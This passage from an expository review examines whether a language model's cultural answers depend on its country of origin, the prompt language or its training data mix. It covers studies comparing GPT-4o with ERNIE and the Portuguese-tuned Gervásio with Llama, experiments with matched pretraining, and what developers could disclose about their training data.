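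The American and Chinese models both matched the United States better than China, and the Chinese models matched the United States more closely than the American ones did. Every prompt told the model which country's citizen to play, so these results show how well models imitate Americans and Chinese people on request. Sukiennik and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to worry about Chinese models imposing misaligned values on users, but the results don't show which values the models express when a user asks for advice.

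The ten models come from only six developers, because three of the Chinese models are different sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of the American ones are from OpenAI. The two groups also differ in size as well as origin. The largest American models are probably many times bigger than any of the Chinese ones, although their sizes are estimates.

### Separating origin from prompt language

A factorial design tests every combination of two factors. Hu, Peng and colleagues used one in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) to study model origin and prompt language. They gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, eight psychological tasks in English and Chinese, with 100 runs of each combination. American and Chinese image generators did the drawing tasks.

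In one task, the model had to choose which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, because it is found there, while Americans more often pair it with the dog, because both are animals. The table shows average scores for the first kind of pairing. Readers can calculate GPT-4o's scores from the published averages.

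| | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.30 | 8.90 | 8.10 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.78 | 5.30 | 6.04 |
| Average | 7.04 | 7.10 | |

GPT-4o gave the typically East Asian answer more often than ERNIE, the opposite of what one would expect from their origins. Chinese prompts raised GPT-4o's score by 1.60 and lowered ERNIE's by 1.48. These large effects nearly cancel out when the two models' scores are averaged, so the paper reports no overall effect of language.

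Across all the tasks, the study made 18 comparisons with human patterns. The difference between the models matched the human pattern in 7 of them, and the difference between the prompt languages matched it in 8, so neither a model's origin nor the prompt language reliably predicted how the models would answer.

The design supports conclusions about prompt language much better than conclusions about origin. Each model was prompted in both languages, so differences in training between models cannot explain why its answers changed with the language. The prompts were not perfectly matched, however. In one scenario, the colleague who is always late is called Z in the English version and Xiao Li, an ordinary Chinese name, in the Chinese version. The study includes only one developer per country, so a hundred runs can show that GPT-4o differs from ERNIE, but not that American models in general differ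 from Chinese ones.

Hu, Peng and colleagues also suggest that post-training obscures cultural differences by making models answer like a cheerful assistant. When asked in English how often it would ideally feel calm, pleasant emotions, ERNIE gave the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. Post-training could explain this, but the researchers had no version of ERNIE from before post-training to compare it with.

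A model's origin may matter more for its knowledge than for its values. In Zhang and colleagues' study, six Chinese models had an average adjusted advantage of 1.44 for Chinese over English on cultural questions, compared with 0.74 for other models. Models from the United Arab Emirates and France also had an advantage in their home languages, though the study included only two from the Emirates and three from France. Two models built for European languages in general had no such advantage.

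### A Portuguese model and its parent

Comparing a model with a further-trained version of itself removes many of these differences, because both have the same size, architecture and pretraining. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) checked a new test of Portuguese culture this way, by comparing Gervásio, a family of Llama models trained further on Portuguese, with the original Llama models. If Gervásio is better suited to Portugal, a good test should detect the difference.

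Nine Portuguese students wrote the test's 327 questions. Each question had to ask about something anyone educated in Portugal would know, without mentioning the country, as in "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" Its answer also had to differ from the one people in other Portuguese-speaking countries would give. The researchers ran the test once with the questions alone and once with an instruction to assume a Portuguese context.

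| | Questions alone | Portugal named | Gain | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 21.1 points | 35% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 37.6 points | 51% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3% | 38.5% | 27.2 points | 31% |
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 40.4% | 30.6 points | 34% |

Without the instruction, the larger Gervásio answered 46 more questions correctly than its parent. On a Portuguese version of BLEnD, whose questions often name the country, it led by less than two percentage points. Branco and colleagues conclude that their test is better at distinguishing specialised models from general ones. The evidence comes mostly from the larger pair, because the smaller Gervásio answered only five more questions correctly than its parent, a difference that could easily be chance.

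Naming Portugal reversed the order of both pairs. The differences are small (eight questions for the larger pair), so each Gervásio and its parent are probably about equal. The extra training seems to have made the larger model more likely to treat questions in European Portuguese as being about Portugal, without adding much knowledge of the country. This is the same problem as with models A and B, since a model that already answers for the right country has less to gain from a cue.

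A company that runs a chatbot for Portugal can name the country in an instruction at the start of every conversation. That instruction raised the larger Llama's score by 37.6 points, compared with 14.1 points for the further training. Branco and colleagues argue that scores with the country named are inflated, because people don't normally tell a chatbot where they live. The best choice therefore depends on whether the service knows where its users are.

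The question-writing rules may also favour specialised models, because the students were told that ChatGPT and similar systems should ideally get the answer wrong. Selecting questions this way lowers the scores of general models, especially those that make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

### Controls for further training

Because Gervásio and Llama share a parent model, it is reasonable to attribute the difference between them to the further training, but not to the Portuguese in particular. Extra training might have changed the model's behaviour whatever the language. The same is true of the Arabic training of Llama 2 in Jian and colleagues' 59-country study. A control would train the same parent on an equal amount of similar material in another language.

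In *Cultural (In)Competence*, Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026) built such a control by training three small models on English and Dutch versions of the same three collections of instructions. The models, which came from American, French and Chinese developers, had to judge whether people in the United States, the Netherlands or China would recognise a statement as a stereotype. At first, they answered yes far too often. Even GPT-5.2, included for comparison, correctly rejected only 13% of the statements that Americans would not recognise.

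Further training reduced these false alarms, but the results did not improve steadily as the number of examples rose from 10,000 to 200,000. People wrote one of the English collections of training examples, while GPT-4 produced its Dutch counterpart, so a difference between the English-trained and Dutch-trained models could come from the author as well as the language.

The kind of text a model is trained on may matter as much as the language. *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026) trained the same three models on 9 to 13 datasets in each of Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, with sources ranging from exams to social media. A design like this can test whether two Arabic datasets have different effects, which would be missed if models were compared only by the share of Arabic in their training data.

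Researchers can also follow one model through its post-training, as Ziaei did with Llama 3.1 70B. The first stage halved the spread of the model's answers, and later stages changed it little, leaving it at 0.64 and then 0.60 of the human level. Meta's post-trained version of the same base model had a spread of 0.71 of the human level, with almost the same accuracy. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so the difference between the two versions may be due to chance. The halving may also partly reflect the change in prompt format, since the base model continued plain text while the later versions received a chat prompt.

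### Training matched models from scratch

Unlike these studies, *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) varies the pretraining mix itself, across 40 small models with 310 million parameters each. Some were trained only on English, and others on English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and Indonesian. All had the same architecture, training recipe, data source and tokenizer, the program that splits text into units for the model.

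A bilingual model is trained on either more total text than an English-only model or less English. Either could explain a difference between the models, and no single comparison can rule out both, so the researchers made two, one with equal total text and one with equal English text. In the table, 1,500 training steps cover about 50 million tokens (words or word fragments). The last two columns show the typical difference between the models' internal representations, beyond what random variation in training would produce.

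| Held equal | English-only model | Bilingual model | Same English documents | Different English documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 1,500 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.53 | 0.32 |

To get these figures, the researchers compared the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. They rotated one model's representations to match another's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then compared where each model placed 1,000 other English concepts on 50 scales, such as one from white to red. Training on Chinese might, for example, move "wedding dress" towards red.

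English-only models trained from different random starting points also differed slightly from one another, so the researchers subtracted the average of these differences from the difference between each bilingual model and an English-only one. The result was above zero in all 32 comparisons, though some estimates were very uncertain. The second language had therefore changed how the models represented English concepts, and neither a smaller amount of English nor extra training could explain the change.

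The experiment provides weaker evidence about particular languages, because each bilingual condition had only one random starting point, so a difference between the Chinese and Persian models could be partly due to chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the models' representations rather than their answers. A model may place "wedding dress" closer to red and still recommend a white one. Testing whether the answers change too would require larger models that can answer the questions in a cultural benchmark.

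*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) is closer to that goal because it studied knowledge. In experiments with English and Arabic, small models kept much of what they learned in one language separate from what they learned in the other. Swapping some words for their translations during pretraining largely failed to fix this, as did training the models to represent equivalent passages alike. The problem was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. If the same is true of today's largest models, the training mix affects which facts a model can use in each language, and a benchmark with only English prompts would miss some of what the model learned in Arabic.

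### What would support a causal claim

Only matched pretraining, in which everything but the language mix is held constant, can show that the mix caused a difference between models. Training copies of the same model further can support a claim about the added material, if a control copy is trained on similar material in another language. Comparisons of finished models, including Rystrøm and colleagues' regression and the studies of origin, can rank models and suggest explanations, but cannot establish causes.

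To test how the language mix affects cultural adaptability, a developer could train medium-sized models in which Arabic makes up 1%, 5% or 20% of the text, with three random seeds for each share. All nine models would get the same post-training. Researchers would test them on Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia in English and Arabic, with and without naming the country. The developer would also train a second set of models with the amount of English held fixed, since raising the Arabic share would otherwise reduce it.

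If more Arabic training text raised the scores for Egypt and Morocco even on English prompts, but left the gain from the cue unchanged for all three countries, it would have added knowledge without making the models more adaptable. If scores for Egypt rose only when the prompt was in Arabic and did not name a country, the models would mainly have learned a new default, as the larger Gervásio seems to have done. A larger gain from the cue in all three countries would be the best evidence that a more varied mix improves adaptability.

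### What developers would have to disclose

Few outside researchers can afford such experiments with large models, so they depend on what developers publish. The factors that Mukherjee and colleagues held equal are a good guide to what a fair comparison requires.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Tokens in each language, and how often documents repeat | A percentage alone hides the amount of text |
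| Countries the text came from, where known | Arabic text may come mostly from Egypt or mostly from Morocco |
| Share of translated and machine-written text | Translated pages may describe another country's customs |
| Languages, writers and raters used in post-training | Post-training can change answers without changing the pretraining mix |
| Parent model and any model used as a teacher | A model can inherit the effects of another model's mix |
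| Versions from before and after post-training | Researchers can then test the effect of post-training directly |

A language's percentage of the training data can be misleading when models were trained on different amounts of text. A model with 5% Arabic in 10 trillion tokens was trained on 500 billion tokens of Arabic, while one with 20% in 1 trillion was trained on only 200 billion.

If developers disclosed how much of their training data is in each language, researchers could analyse the mix directly instead of guessing it from where the developer is based. They still couldn't tell from a ranking alone whether the mix caused a difference in scores, because developers who collect more Arabic text may also hire more Arabic-speaking raters. Companies that regard the exact figures as trade secrets could publish ranges, such as 1% to 5%, or give the figures to an independent auditor. Until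 they do, benchmark reports can still show the raw score and the gain from the cue in separate columns, identify which models share a parent model, and leave open why one model outscores another.
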